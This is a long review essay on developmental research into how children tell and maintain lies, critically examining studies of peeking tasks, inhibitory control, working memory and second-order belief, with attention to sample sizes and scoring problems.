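One result seems to count against conflict inhibition, but it is weak evidence. The Polish children also played a computer game in which they had to press a red button for a dog or a cat but not for a frog. Of the five frogs, liars correctly ignored 2.36 on average and confessors 2.46. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues class this as a conflict task, but when the frog appears the child only has to do nothing, which is rather like waiting. Also, only 11 liars and 13 confessors completed the game. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed a gap as large as the one Williams found with whispering.

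So the evidence links lying more strongly to conflict inhibition than to delay inhibition, but conflict tests also require children to remember more. Jarrett therefore describes the shape Stroop as a test of both inhibitory control and working memory. Children who do well on it may be more likely to lie because they are better at resisting the wrong response, better at remembering what they meant to say, or both.

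### What a toddler's "yes" or "no" means

All these comparisons assume that a peeker who says "yes" is confessing and a peeker who says "no" is lying. Researchers can check this by asking children who didn't peek the same question. Evans and Lee had only 13 such children and said this was too few to tell whether toddlers simply tend to say "yes". Williams had seven, and Leduc and colleagues had four.

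Białecka-Pikul and colleagues had 163, because only 35 percent of their 252 children peeked. Of those 163, 40 percent said that they had peeked.

| | Said "yes" | Said "no" | Gave no answer | Not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeked (89 children) | 25 | 12 | 24 | 28 |
| Did not peek (163 children) | 65 | 60 | 38 | 0 |

(The researcher didn't ask 28 of the peekers because the toy was in plain view when she turned round.)

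Among the children who said either "yes" or "no", 68 percent of the peekers said "yes", as did 52 percent of the others. In groups like these, that difference could be due to chance. The answers therefore gave the adult very little information about who had peeked. Of all the children who answered, 23 percent had peeked, compared with 28 percent of those who said "yes" and 17 percent of those who said "no".

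The figures are even consistent with no lying at all. Suppose that 16 percent of the children answered accurately, and that the other 84 percent ignored what had happened and said "yes" 62 percent of the time. Then 52 percent of the non-peekers and 68 percent of the peekers would say "yes", as the researchers observed, and all 12 false denials would come from children answering more or less at random. Some children may still have lied, since other mixtures that include real liars would fit just as well. But the example shows that a denial from a child this age is poor evidence of a lie, and that a confession is poor evidence of honesty.

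The researchers' main figure, that 27 percent of peekers lied, is even weaker. It includes 12 children who didn't answer when asked about peeking and then failed to name the toy. They were 12 of the 18 silent peekers (67 percent) who answered when the adult asked what was in the box. But 15 of the 23 peekers (65 percent) who had already said "yes", and so had little left to hide, also failed to name it. Toddlers evidently fail to name a toy for many reasons, and there is no good case for treating the silent children as liars. Without them, at most 12 of the 61 peekers (20 percent) who were asked about peeking lied.

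The high rate of false confessions may be partly due to this version of the task. In the first two rounds, the adult let the children look into the box or lift it, so a child who said "yes" after the third round might have been truthfully describing the earlier ones. In Williams's version, the children had to guess every toy without turning round, so they had no permitted peeking to remember. We won't know how often non-peekers would falsely confess in her version until someone repeats it with many more of them.

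A tendency to say "yes" could also explain why inhibitory control is associated with lying. If "yes" is a toddler's usual reply to an adult's question, then saying "no" takes control whether or not it is true. Some of the Polish results fit this explanation. Among the children who didn't peek, and so had nothing to hide, those who correctly said "no" had shown better control six months earlier, waiting 82 seconds for the snack compared with 65 for those who falsely said "yes". But if this were the whole explanation, the peekers who denied peeking should also have waited longer than those who confessed, and they hadn't. That comparison is weak, however, because it involved only 41 children and about half of the "liars" had never said "no".

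Researchers could separate the two explanations by reversing the question. If the adult asked "Did you keep facing the wall?", a child who had peeked would have to say "yes" to lie. If children with better inhibitory control still lied more often, they would have to be suppressing the truth and not just the habit of saying "yes".

Some evidence suggests that toddlers who say "no" understand what they are doing. Williams showed children pictures of characters who named an object correctly or incorrectly, and asked whether each was telling the truth or a lie. Children who had lied about peeking recognised 66 percent of the lies, while confessors recognised 47 percent, which is about chance. Williams sees this as support for the view that early lies are intentional. But only 11 of her 17 liars completed the test, and children who listen carefully to questions would probably both score higher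 on it and be less likely to say "yes" by default.

The doubt about whether false denials are deliberate applies mainly to two-year-olds. Children who answer at random and have no preference for "yes" will deny peeking about half the time, so random answers are unlikely to explain the nine denials out of ten in Evans and Lee's oldest group. Klafka's finding that children lie selectively at three but not at two also suggests that their denials become more deliberate around age three.

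### Who peeks in the first place

Only peekers can lie about peeking, so comparing liars with confessors leaves out the children who resisted, who tend to have better inhibitory control. In the Polish study, these children waited longer for the snack at age two and, at two and a half, correctly ignored 3.5 of the five frogs on average, compared with 2.3 for the peekers. The researchers also compared the confessors and the liars separately with the children who neither peeked nor said that they had. Failing to wait for the snack multiplied the odds of being a peeker who confessed by 6.4 and the odds of being a peeker who lied by 6.5. The waiting test therefore predicted peeking well but did not help predict which peekers would lie.

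Leaving out the children who resist peeking can hide a real link between inhibitory control and lying, because the remaining children differ less in their control. It can also create a false one. In a hypothetical group of children, half have good control and half have poor control. Half of each set are bold, meaning that breaking a rule doesn't trouble them much, and the rest are timid. The timid children with good control don't peek, and all the others do. Among the peekers, 50 percent of bold children lie but only 10 percent of timid ones do, whatever their control. All the peekers with good control are bold, so 50 percent of them lie. The peekers with poor control are half bold and half timid, so 30 percent of them lie. A researcher who tested only peekers would find that children with good control lie more, although control has no effect on lying in this example.

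Selection is a more serious problem when more children resist peeking. Few resisted in the studies that found a link among toddlers, with 80 percent peeking in Evans and Lee's experiment, 89 percent in Williams's and 94 percent in Leduc and colleagues'. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the link in those studies. The problem is much greater in the Polish study, where nearly two-thirds of the children resisted and the researchers had to exclude the 28 peekers who had left the toy in view and may have been the most impulsive of all. Its failure to find a difference between liars and confessors is therefore weak evidence about toddlers in general.

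It isn't clear why so few of the Polish children peeked. Many had a parent in the room, but those without one peeked just as often. The researcher turned her back for 30 seconds instead of a minute, but this probably made little difference, because Williams's peekers looked after nine seconds on average. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues suggest that Polish toddlers may be more inclined to follow social rules, and that bending down to look through a slot may take more effort than turning round.

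### False statements without a broken rule

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by asking every child to say something false. Williams, Ahern and Lyon (2019) did this with 158 children aged two to five in *The Relation Between Young Children's False Statements and Response Latency*, using the bird-and-fish game from the experiment by Ahern and colleagues. The children also did the day–night task, and their scores on it were unrelated to how well they made false statements.

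This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that lying depends on conflict inhibition. The two tasks look very similar, since in both the child has to look at a picture and call it something else. If inhibitory control helped with either, one would expect the scores to rise together. The day–night task may simply have been too hard for the youngest children, and a test that nearly every child fails can't measure differences between them. The shape Stroop that Evans and Lee used is better suited to two-year-olds. The fish game also has no adult who might find out the truth, and that risk is what makes a real denial tempting to abandon. A child who wants to hide that they broke a rule may need to control fear or guilt as well as hold back the true answer, and the game doesn't test whether they can control those feelings.

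How long children take to lie seems to depend on the kind of question. When Williams and colleagues asked "What do you have?", children took longer to answer falsely than truthfully, as Walczyk's model predicts when the speaker has to make up a specific false answer. When the researchers asked whether the child had won or lost, only the older children were slower to answer falsely. The younger children seem to have said what they wanted to be true without first working out that it was false.

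"Did you peek?" is more like the second kind of question than the first, because a child can answer it with one word that also expresses a wish. A false "no" may therefore take little inhibitory control for a two-year-old, except perhaps the control needed not to say "yes". That would fit the small overall correlation between executive function and children's lying (r = 0.13) in the meta-analysis that Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues report that the correlation in the same analysis is weaker for initial lies than for lie maintenance.

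## Keeping later answers consistent with a lie

After a child lies about peeking, the adult asks her what she thinks the toy is. To stay consistent, the child has to answer as if she had kept her back turned and knew only that something under the cloth plays classical music, even though she has just seen a red dog.

### What the liar has to keep track of

To do this on purpose, she has to remember both what the toy is and that she said she didn't look. She has to realise that the adult was out of the room and doesn't know whether she peeked. She must also work out that the adult expects her to know only what she could have learned about the toy by listening.

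A bare denial doesn't require that last step, but answering the follow-up question does. "A red dog" gives her away because the adult thinks she couldn't have known that. To foresee this, she has to think about what the adult thinks she knows. That thought has the same nested form as a second-order belief, so psychologists expect children who understand such beliefs to be better at controlling semantic leakage.

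A liar can also reveal information nobody asked for. Yeter, Kooi and colleagues (2025), in *It takes one to know one*, told 128 Dutch-speaking children aged 4 to 14 a story about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed. She asks her two sons who put something there. Peter says he didn't put anything in her bed, and Tom says he didn't put an apple in her bed, although she never mentioned one. The children identified Tom from this slip with 73 percent accuracy, and performance reached its ceiling at age 12. Those who understood first-order beliefs did better, even after the researchers controlled for age.

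Preventing a leak like Tom's should be harder than noticing one. A listener has to compare what Tom mentioned with what his mother had told him, but a liar has to check her own answer in the same way before she gives it, while the truth is on her mind.

The child with the red dog can avoid revealing what she saw in several ways, some harder than others. The simplest is to say "I don't know", which she could do by following a rule such as "don't say what you saw", without thinking about the adult's beliefs. But this may look odd if she guessed eagerly in the earlier rounds. A wrong guess looks more natural, but she has to come up with one, and it should fit what she was allowed to hear. After classical music, for example, "a radio" would be a sensible guess, unlike "a cow".

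She can also name the toy correctly and invent a reason, such as having one at home that plays the same tune. This takes more work, because the reason has to explain how she could know the name without peeking, and the adult may be able to check it. But once she has blurted out the name, she can no longer pretend not to know it. Trum describes older children using both methods, sometimes feigning ignorance and sometimes making up further lies to explain what they know.

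For *Truthful but Misleading*, researchers gave Chinese children aged 6 to 18 a knowledge test with some questions they couldn't solve without cheating, then asked the cheaters how they had got those questions right. The researchers wanted to study how children lie by making true statements. A child who answers "I read a lot" may well be telling the truth, and she has less to remember because she hasn't invented any details that she might later contradict.

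### Fitting one falsehood to different questions

Even when an adult supplies the lie, a child may not be able to adapt it to each new question. Ahern and colleagues measured this with a game in which children looked at a fish and won by claiming to have a bird. To keep up this claim, they had to answer "yes" to "Do you have a bird?", "no" to "Do you have a fish?" and "bird" to "What do you have?" The table gives the percentage of children at each age who gave the winning reply every time.

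| Age | "Do you win?" or "Do you lose?" | "Do you have a bird?" or "Do you have a fish?" | "What do you have?" | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years 7 months to 3 years 6 months | 29 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 years 7 months to 4 years 6 months | 54 | 47 | 55 | 31 |
| 4 years 7 months to 5 years 7 months | 63 | 63 | 78 | 50 |

On average, the youngest children did worse on the open questions than on the yes-or-no questions about the picture. Yet seven of them answered all the open questions perfectly, while only one did so on the yes-or-no questions. Ahern and colleagues suggest that this is because the open questions always took the same one-word reply, whereas the yes-or-no questions required the child to switch between "yes" and "no". So a few three-year-olds could repeat a false word but couldn't adjust the claim behind it. However, a perfect score was harder to get on the yes-or-no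 questions partly because there were six of them and only three open questions.

The youngest children also did worse because they tended to say "yes". When the experimenter asked whether they had a cow, which was false under any version of the story, the youngest children said "no" only 48 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent in the oldest group. Older children still made false statements more successfully after the researchers adjusted for this tendency. The improvement on the yes-or-no questions was sharpest at around three years and seven months, although the groups on either side of that age had only 17 and 14 children.

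Half of the oldest children still made at least one mistake. The group averaged about 85 percent over the 15 questions, so the half who made mistakes must have averaged about 70 percent. That means they gave about four or five honest or muddled answers each, on average, and in a real interrogation one such answer might be enough to expose the lie.

The game made lying easier than usual in some ways. The experimenter told the children what to say, rehearsed it with them and reacted to every answer, so they could learn from their mistakes. But it made lying harder in one way, because the children could see the fish as they answered, while a child who has peeked at a toy can answer with the toy under a cloth.

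### Three- and four-year-olds hiding what they saw

O'Connor, Dykstra and Evans (2020) studied lie maintenance with the temptation resistance task. Hamzagic's *The emerging ability to maintain lies in pre-school aged children* describes giving the task to 93 three- and four-year-olds, with an elephant as the forbidden toy. The experimenter asked the children whether they had peeked, then asked them to guess what the toy was without hearing any sound.

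Of the 50 children who lied about peeking, 18 (36 percent) did not name the elephant. Most of these preschoolers gave themselves away, but they still did clearly better than the toddlers in Williams's 2016 study, where none of the 17 liars kept up the lie.

The children also took four tests of executive function. They were more likely to maintain their lies if they did better on the day–night task or on the Tower of London, a planning test in which the child moves rings between pegs to copy a pattern. Backward digit span, the working memory test, did not predict whether children maintained their lies. The bear–dragon task, in which the child has to obey one puppet and ignore the other, didn't either.

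The day–night and bear–dragon tasks are both supposed to measure inhibitory control, but only the day–night task predicted maintenance. This may be because it has more in common with the follow-up question. In both, a word comes to mind and the child has to say a different one, whereas in the bear–dragon task she only has to do nothing when the dragon gives an order. The same distinction, between replacing a response and withholding it, helped to explain which tests predicted toddlers' false denials. However, "I don't know" would still count as maintaining the lie, and a child who says that hasn't had to find another name for the toy.

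It is harder to say why planning should help. A child who plans ahead might foresee the follow-up question and have a wrong guess ready. But as Hamzagic points out, the researchers scored the Tower of London by time and number of moves, and neither measures planning directly. A child who rushes will waste moves whether or not she can plan, so the test probably also measures some inhibitory control.

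The failure to find a link with working memory isn't strong evidence against one. A comparison of 18 children with 32 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Repeating digits backwards may also be too hard for many three-year-olds, in which case the test would hardly distinguish between them. The small groups make the positive findings less certain too, since two of the four tests could have predicted maintenance partly by luck.

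Another problem with the scoring is that a child could fail to name the elephant without trying to hide anything. She may not have seen it well, or may have forgotten it or lost interest. Even among the Polish toddlers who had already confessed, most failed to name the toy. This should happen less often at three and four, but it probably still happens, so some of the 18 successful liars may not have been hiding the elephant. If some had forgotten it, poor memory would have helped them pass, which could conceal a real benefit of good memory. The scoring would also fail a child who named the elephant but gave an ingenious reason, even though her story was consistent.

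A correct answer, by contrast, is good evidence of peeking. Suppose that one innocent child in twenty would guess an elephant by luck. Since 64 percent of the liars named it, a liar is about 13 times as likely as an innocent child to say "elephant". An innocent child is only about 2.6 times as likely as a liar not to name it (95 percent against 36), so a child who doesn't say "elephant" avoids exposing herself but does little to prove that she didn't peek.

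Williams and colleagues found no link between day–night scores and false statements in the bird-and-fish game. This seems to conflict with O'Connor's result, since the children were of similar ages and took the same inhibition test. The results may differ because the game supplied the false word, whereas a child who has seen the elephant has to find her own. If so, inhibitory control may matter most when the child has to hold back a true answer and look for a replacement at the same time. But O'Connor's result comes from 50 liars and Williams and colleagues' from 158 children, so the difference could also be chance. Skill at labelling other people's statements as true or not true did predict success in the game.

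### Explaining evidence that the adult can see

So far, the child has had to keep something out of her answers. Sometimes the adult already has evidence of the misdeed, and the child has to make something up to explain it. Ahern and colleagues predicted that children would lie less if peeking meant opening a window that they couldn't close again, because the evidence would still be visible when the adult asked.

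Evans, Xu and Lee (2011), in *When All Signs Point to You*, used a similar trap to test how well children's lies fitted the evidence. They left 247 Chinese children aged three to five alone with an upturned cup and told them not to lift it. Lifting it spilled the contents. The experimenter then returned and asked whether the child had peeked and how the contents had ended up on the table, so a child who denied peeking still had to explain the spill. By about four or five, children could give a false explanation consistent with the spill, and the explanations became more sophisticated with age.

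In a second experiment with 252 four-year-olds, children with better theory of mind and better inhibitory control were more likely to tell a lie that fitted the evidence. This is evidence that inhibitory control plays a role in later answers as well as in the first "no", and the sample was much larger than O'Connor's.

Four-year-olds seem surprisingly capable here, given how many children of that age name a toy they claim not to have seen. The spill may be easier to lie about because the adult can see it too. While it is in view, the child can't forget that it needs explaining, whereas a child lying about the elephant has no such reminder. The child with the spill also doesn't have to imagine how much an innocent child would know. She only needs to understand that the adult didn't see how it happened, which is much simpler than working out what the adult thinks she knows.

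### Second-order belief

Several studies suggest that more complicated thinking becomes important to lying as children get older. Talwar and Lee called toddlers' false denials "primary lies" and described two later stages. As Yeter and colleagues summarise them, children begin to tell secondary lies between three and four, when they deny a misdeed and try to look honest but still give themselves away. Between six and eight, they begin to tell tertiary lies, which they fit to what the listener knows.

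Talwar and Lee's 2008 study of three- to eight-year-olds provides much of the support for these stages. Inhibitory control and an understanding of first-order belief predicted the initial lie, while understanding second-order belief predicted lie maintenance. The children who could maintain their lies were therefore not simply the best initial liars.

Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007), in *Lying in the Elementary School Years*, found the same link in a trivia game. They left 172 children aged 6 to 11 alone with the answer to a question and told them not to look. About half peeked, and most of those denied it. Children who were older or who scored higher on second-order belief gave later answers that were more consistent with their denials. According to *Truthful but Misleading*, older children were not more likely to lie, so the improvement over these years was in keeping a lie going.

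That improvement may level off. *Truthful but Misleading* also cites a study of 108 children aged 8 to 16 in which the ability to hide incriminating knowledge did not reliably differ between age groups. Children may have most of the abilities these tests require by about age eight, or the tests may be too easy to distinguish ten-year-olds from teenagers.

One reason to be careful about the role of second-order belief is that O'Connor's preschoolers were well below the age at which children usually pass second-order tests, yet 18 of them didn't name the elephant. Some may have avoided naming it by accident, but others could have followed the rule of not saying what they saw. Second-order understanding is probably unnecessary for feigning ignorance. It should help more with choosing a believable wrong guess or noticing that a right one needs explaining. Studies that score only whether the child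 names the toy can't separate these skills.

Tests of second-order belief also depend on memory. In the story that Yeter and colleagues used, Kevin puts his chocolate in a drawer and his sister Marieke moves it to a toy box. He sees her do it through the window, but she doesn't know that. Their mother then moves the chocolate to a TV stand. To say where Marieke thinks Kevin will look, a child has to keep track of three hiding places and who saw each move. A child who does well may have a good grasp of other minds, a good working memory, or both. The children in that study, whose average age was nine, got 97 percent of the control questions right, so remembering the plot wasn't much of a problem for them. It could be harder for the younger children in Talwar and Lee's study.

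Children's understanding of other minds keeps developing after they pass these tests, and it still predicts how well they maintain a lie. Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors Involved in Primary School-age*, studied 196 children aged 9 to 11 with a trivia game. They also tested whether the children understood that two people can interpret the same thing differently, for example by asking what two newcomers would each make of an ambiguous drawing. Children who understood this better were better at maintaining their lies, and also more likely to cheat and lie.

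Prodan and colleagues suggest that such children can adjust a lie to suit different listeners, but their game had only one listener, so it doesn't test that idea directly. They also examined the influence of parenting, family income and education, and bilingualism. They didn't examine executive function, so their result doesn't show whether understanding minds helps beyond what memory and inhibition contribute.

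### Nine- to twelve-year-olds under cross-examination

A court may question a child for much longer and from more angles than a psychologist does in an experiment with a toy. In *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports*, Saykaly (2015) imitated this with children aged 9 to 12, who gave true or false reports of an event. The false reports either denied something that had happened or claimed something that hadn't. Interviewers used open questions and more specific prompts. To increase the mental load, they also asked the children to go through the events in order and in reverse.

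Overall, 69 percent of the children maintained their reports. This figure includes the truth-tellers, who found it easier, so the liars' rate must have been below 69 percent. If the two groups were the same size, the liars' rate must also have been at least 38 percent, which is what it would have been if every truth-teller had been consistent.

The children had trouble recounting events in order, either forwards or backwards. Those who told the truth also found this hard, so a muddled sequence is poor evidence that a child is lying.

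Saykaly then asked young adults to judge which reports were true. They were right 49.4 percent of the time after the direct examination (the first round of questioning, which in court comes from the side that called the witness) and 52.3 percent after the cross-examination, when guessing would give 50 percent. They judged the false reports more accurately after the cross-examination, but their overall accuracy rose only slightly.

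Semantic leakage may be part of the reason. Yeter and colleagues cite earlier work in which adults spotted lies no better than chance when there was no leak, but used a leak when there was one. Yet at least some of Saykaly's liars contradicted themselves, which should have helped the adults. Either the adults missed the contradictions, or they didn't take them as signs of lying. Honest children contradict themselves too, so it may be sensible to ignore some inconsistencies.

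In the last part of the dissertation, Saykaly looked at which of the children's abilities predicted how accurately adults judged them. During the direct examination, only inhibitory control, as measured by a Stroop test, predicted accuracy. During the cross-examination, theory of mind, planning and working memory did.

This seems to fit the idea that a liar needs inhibitory control to give the first answer, and memory and planning once the questions become harder. But the abilities predicted how accurately adults judged the children, not how consistent the children were, and in the cross-examination they did so whether or not the child was lying. If a good working memory made children more convincing, adults would misjudge liars with good memories more often and truth-tellers with good memories less often. The link did not depend on who was lying, which suggests that these abilities affected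 how easy the children were to judge, not specifically how well they deceived.

### How few questions most tests ask

Saykaly complains that most earlier studies of children's false reports relied on "one or two short statements". In O'Connor's experiment, a single answer determined whether a child counted as maintaining the lie. Even the full toy task adds only one more question, and the exchange ends soon after the child peeks.

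The number of questions matters because small chances of a slip add up. If a child has a 90 percent chance of keeping each answer consistent with her lie, and any slip exposes her, she will get through two questions 81 percent of the time and ten questions only 35 percent of the time, assuming her answers are independent. Real answers aren't independent, since a child who hits on a good story may find the next question easier, and one who has just slipped may panic. Still, two children who look equally skilled after one question could do very differently after ten.

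Short tests also require little memory, because the child said "no" only a moment ago and may not have invented any details to keep straight. At home, a parent might ask again at bedtime or compare her story with her brother's the next day. If a study using the toy task finds no link between working memory and maintaining a lie, that could simply be because the children had almost nothing to remember.

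## Working memory and the tracking of a false story

A liar seems to need working memory both to hold the truth in mind and to turn it into something else. *Lie construction affects information storage under high memory load condition* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these two uses compete. Participants held four or six items in mind while answering questions about them truthfully or falsely, and the researchers recorded a brain signal that tracks how many items a person is holding. Constructing a lie affected storage when there were six items. A child lying about a toy has less to remember than these participants did, but young children also have less working memory capacity.

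Most theories of working memory distinguish a verbal part, for words and letters, from a visuo-spatial part, for shapes and locations. A person can be strong in one and weak in the other. Alloway, McCallum and colleagues (2015), in *Liar, Liar, Working Memory on Fire*, predicted that only the verbal part would help children cover up a lie. That makes sense for most lies, because the questions and the child's answers are in words. But the child may be hiding something she saw, and a lie about where something is, as in the hide-and-seek task, might well depend on spatial memory.

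### A quiz with 26 liars

Alloway and colleagues tested their prediction on six- and seven-year-olds at four British schools. Each child could win a prize by answering three multiple-choice questions. The first two were about dogs and bananas, and after each one the experimenter turned over the card to show the answer in coloured ink above an unrelated picture. The third asked for the name of the boy in "Spaceboy", a cartoon that doesn't exist, so the child could only guess or look. The experimenter told the child not to peek and left for a minute. The back of the card said "Jim" in green ink, above a cartoon monkey.

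When the experimenter returned, she asked whether the child had peeked and what the boy's name was. If the child said "Jim", she asked the child to guess the ink colour and the picture on the back. The researchers called a peeker a good liar if both guesses were wrong and a bad liar if either was right.

Of the 114 children who were told not to look, 28 peeked. Only one of those confessed, so the experiment can't show whether working memory affects the initial lie. Alloway and colleagues also left out a child who denied peeking and then gave the wrong name. She may have misread the card, or she may have answered wrongly on purpose to hide that she had peeked. That left 26 children, 12 good liars and 14 bad ones.

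Another 21 children were allowed to look at the card, and the analysis included 14 of them. The table gives each group's average score on the two memory tests. In the verbal test, children had to remember a series of letters in order while judging whether pairs of letters matched. The spatial test worked the same way with the positions of shapes in a grid.

| | Children | Verbal memory | Spatial memory |
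|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden to look, both guesses wrong ("good liars") | 12 | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| Forbidden to look, at least one guess right ("bad liars") | 14 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Allowed to look, both guesses wrong | 4 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| Allowed to look, at least one guess right | 10 | 44.4 | 53.3 |

When Alloway and colleagues combined the forbidden and permitted groups, children who got both guesses wrong did not differ reliably in working memory from the rest (p = 0.27). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 27 percent of the time. This result doesn't rule out their prediction, because children who had permission to look had no need to lie, so their guesses shouldn't depend on how well they could lie.

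The more relevant test is whether verbal memory was linked to the guesses differently in the two groups. Alloway and colleagues report p = 0.05 for this test, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, but their F value (4.01, with 1 and 36 degrees of freedom) gives a p of about 0.053, just above the cut-off. The result also depends heavily on the four permitted children who got both guesses wrong.

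The follow-up comparison between the 12 good liars and the 14 bad ones looks stronger. The gap in verbal memory was 6.7 points, or about one standard deviation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 12 points. But in groups this small, a gap must be at least 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant result would look large even if the real link were modest.

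The claim that spatial memory doesn't matter has less support. The good liars scored 1.2 points higher on the spatial test, but the confidence interval runs from about −9 to 12, so the true gap could be large in either direction. The researchers would have to compare the verbal and spatial gaps directly to show that verbal memory matters more, and they don't report doing so.

The scoring also makes it hard to tell who was hiding something. Four of the 14 permitted children got both guesses wrong, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the ink and the picture or had forgotten them. If the forbidden children were equally inattentive, about seven of the 12 good liars may simply not have known the answers. This may be an overestimate, because 8 of the 17 permitted children who looked also denied it. Alloway and colleagues suggest that "peeking" may have sounded naughty to them. Forgetfulness is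 still unlikely to explain the result, since it would make children with poor memories look like good liars.

The scoring is also too harsh on some children. After seeing answers in red and blue ink, an innocent child might easily guess green. A peeker who guessed green ink and a picture of a train would be believable but would still count as a bad liar. Guessing "a monkey" is much more incriminating, because the earlier pictures were of a car and a boat.

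Leaving out the children who didn't peek seems a less serious problem here than in studies of inhibitory control. Their verbal memory scores were almost the same as those of the children who peeked (49.4 and 48.9), so leaving them out probably didn't distort the comparison much. But the children's ages ranged over almost two years, and the researchers don't report adjusting for age. They also didn't measure language ability, inhibitory control or theory of mind, any of which could have helped the good liars.

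Among 26 children who lied about peeking, those who didn't give themselves away tended to remember letters better. Medical Xpress' *Children with good memories are better liars, research shows* (2015) made a broader claim than the data support, that children with good memories are "much better at covering up lies". The good liars did not have especially good memories by the test's own norms. They averaged 93.5 on the recall part of the verbal test, where the norm is 100, and the bad liars averaged 84.3. The norms may not suit these schools, however, where the average was about 88.

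### Older children and the six boxes

Evans and Lee (2011), in *Verbal Deception From Late Childhood to Middle Adolescence*, studied a much wider age range, from 8 to 16. They left participants alone with the answers to a test, and most peeked. Evans and Lee then asked a series of questions to find out who would lie about it and how sophisticated the lies were. Participants also took tests of working memory (backward digit span), planning (the Tower of London) and inhibitory control.

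Executive function was related to how sophisticated the lies were, but not to whether participants lied. Alloway and colleagues report that participants who did better at backward digit span, a test of working memory, were better at avoiding semantic leakage, which means saying things that give away the lie. Williams reports the same for participants who did better at planning. Age is an obvious alternative explanation when participants' ages vary so widely, but it is a weaker one than it would be among preschoolers, because the ability to hide incriminating knowledge seems to change little after age eight.

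The lack of a link between working memory and the decision to lie may partly reflect the participants' ages. Williams points out that most children over eight lie in this kind of experiment, which leaves few confessors to compare with the liars. But we would also expect no link if a bare denial takes little memory. A teenager's decision to confess probably depends more on conscience or fear of being caught than on memory.

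Talwar and Lee's 2008 study of three- to eight-year-olds seems to point the other way. In its memory game, children took stickers from six boxes, opening one box per turn. The experimenter shuffled the boxes after each turn, so the children had to remember which ones they had already emptied. Scores did not differ between liars, confessors and children who hadn't peeked.

The digit-span and box-game studies don't conflict. The box-game study found no link between working memory and who told the initial lie, and neither did Evans and Lee, even though they used a verbal test. Evans and Lee did find a link with how well liars covered their tracks, but comparing liars with confessors doesn't measure that. This explanation is simpler than the one Alloway and colleagues suggest, which is that the studies disagree because digit span measures verbal memory and the box game measures visuo-spatial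 memory. The two studies give little reason to think that verbal memory matters more.

The box game may not be a purely spatial test either. The boxes move after every turn, so remembering where a sticker was doesn't help. The child has to remember what the emptied boxes looked like, and if they differ in colour or pattern, she may remember them by naming them to herself.

A fairer study would give the same children both kinds of memory test and score how well they kept up a lie. Alloway and colleagues did this, but with only 26 liars. Varying the lie would also help. If verbal memory matters because lies consist of words, spatial memory should matter more when a child lies about where she went or where she hid something.

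### Tests that require memory and inhibition together

Williams points out that most of the "working memory" tests in research on children's lying also require inhibitory control. In Talwar and Lee's study, for example, children who did better on a Stroop test were more likely to lie. The study can support a link between working memory and lying or count against one, depending on whether one counts the Stroop test or the box game as the measure of working memory.

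This overlap may be useful, because a liar has to remember what she means to say while holding back the true answer. A test that demands both at once may therefore resemble lying more closely than a test of either alone. Williams sees support for this in Evans and Lee's toddler study, where a Stroop-type test predicted lying but waiting to open a gift did not. However, the Stroop-type test also requires children to replace one response with another, which could explain the result without memory.

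Bender's *Children's Lie-Telling and Self-Awareness as an Honesty Promoting Technique* separated the abilities better by giving 64 children several kinds of test. Lying about a toy was not significantly related to tests of inhibitory control alone or to visuo-spatial working memory, but it was significantly related to tests that combined inhibitory control with working memory and to a measure of complex working memory.

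These results fit the proposal, but they come from a small sample in which only the children who peeked could lie about it. Half of the children were also questioned with a technique designed to make them more self-aware, which reduced lying and may have obscured some of the links. The combined tests might also have predicted lying simply because they were better at distinguishing between children of that age. To show that the combination itself matters, a researcher would need to find that the combined tests predict lying better than separate memory and inhibition scores used together.

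Other results fit less well. The day–night task predicted lie maintenance in the preschoolers Hamzagic describes, but the bear–dragon task did not, even though both require a child to remember a rule while holding back a response.

Among older children, memory seems to matter even when the test requires little inhibition. Williams gave 79 children aged 6 to 12 a disappointing prize, and 47 of them told a research assistant that they liked it. These children did better than the honest ones on both digit span and a Stroop test. Nobody had to break a rule before they could lie, so the experiment avoids the problem of studying only children who peeked. Age didn't predict who lied, so the liars probably didn't score better just because they were older.

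Yet in this study working memory was linked to the initial lie, a link Evans and Lee did not find. The 25 children who kept up the lie under further questioning had a better understanding of second-order belief than the others. The results may differ because praising a bad present requires the child to put aside her disappointment while thinking about the giver's feelings, whereas a child who denies peeking only has to say "no". Working memory may not help with simpler lies at younger ages, since Zhao and colleagues found that it didn't predict how preschoolers' lying developed in the hide-and-seek task.

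### Remembering a lie for days

Working memory holds information only briefly. If a mother asks about a broken vase at breakfast and again at bedtime, her son has to retrieve his first answer from long-term memory. He may also need to remember whether he gave that answer to her or to his father. A good digit span doesn't guarantee that he will remember what he said or whom he told.

How much a child needs to remember depends on the lie. If he knocked over a vase and said he never went near it, he can stay consistent by continuing to deny everything, even if he has forgotten the earlier conversation. If he said the cat knocked it over while chasing a fly, he has to remember the cat and the fly.

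Experiments with adults suggest that lying makes it harder to remember the conversation in which one lied. Researchers typically show people a video or pictures, have some of them falsely deny what they saw, and later ask everyone to answer honestly. *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory* reports that people who denied a detail are less likely than truth-tellers to remember whether they discussed it, an effect called denial-induced forgetting. *Simulating denial increases false memory rates for abuse unrelated information* describes one proposed explanation, that denying a detail suppresses the memory and makes it harder to retrieve. Another is that people who deny a detail don't rehearse it as truth-tellers do.

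Battista, Otgaar and colleagues (2021), in *The role of executive functions in the effects of lying on memory*, asked whether good executive function protects liars from this forgetting. They showed 147 Italian students a video of an electrician stealing from a house and then questioned them as if they were witnesses at a police station. A third of the students told the truth, a third denied everything and a third made up false details. For example, when asked what vehicle the man arrived in, a truth-teller would say a blue van, a denier would say he had no vehicle, and a fabricator might say a green car.

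Two days later, all the students answered honestly. They were asked whether they had discussed particular details in the interview. For details they had discussed, the truth-tellers were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the deniers and 79 percent for the fabricators. Making things up also worsened memory of the video. The fabricators correctly recalled 24 percent of the details they had been questioned about, while the truth-tellers recalled 46 percent and the deniers 49 percent.

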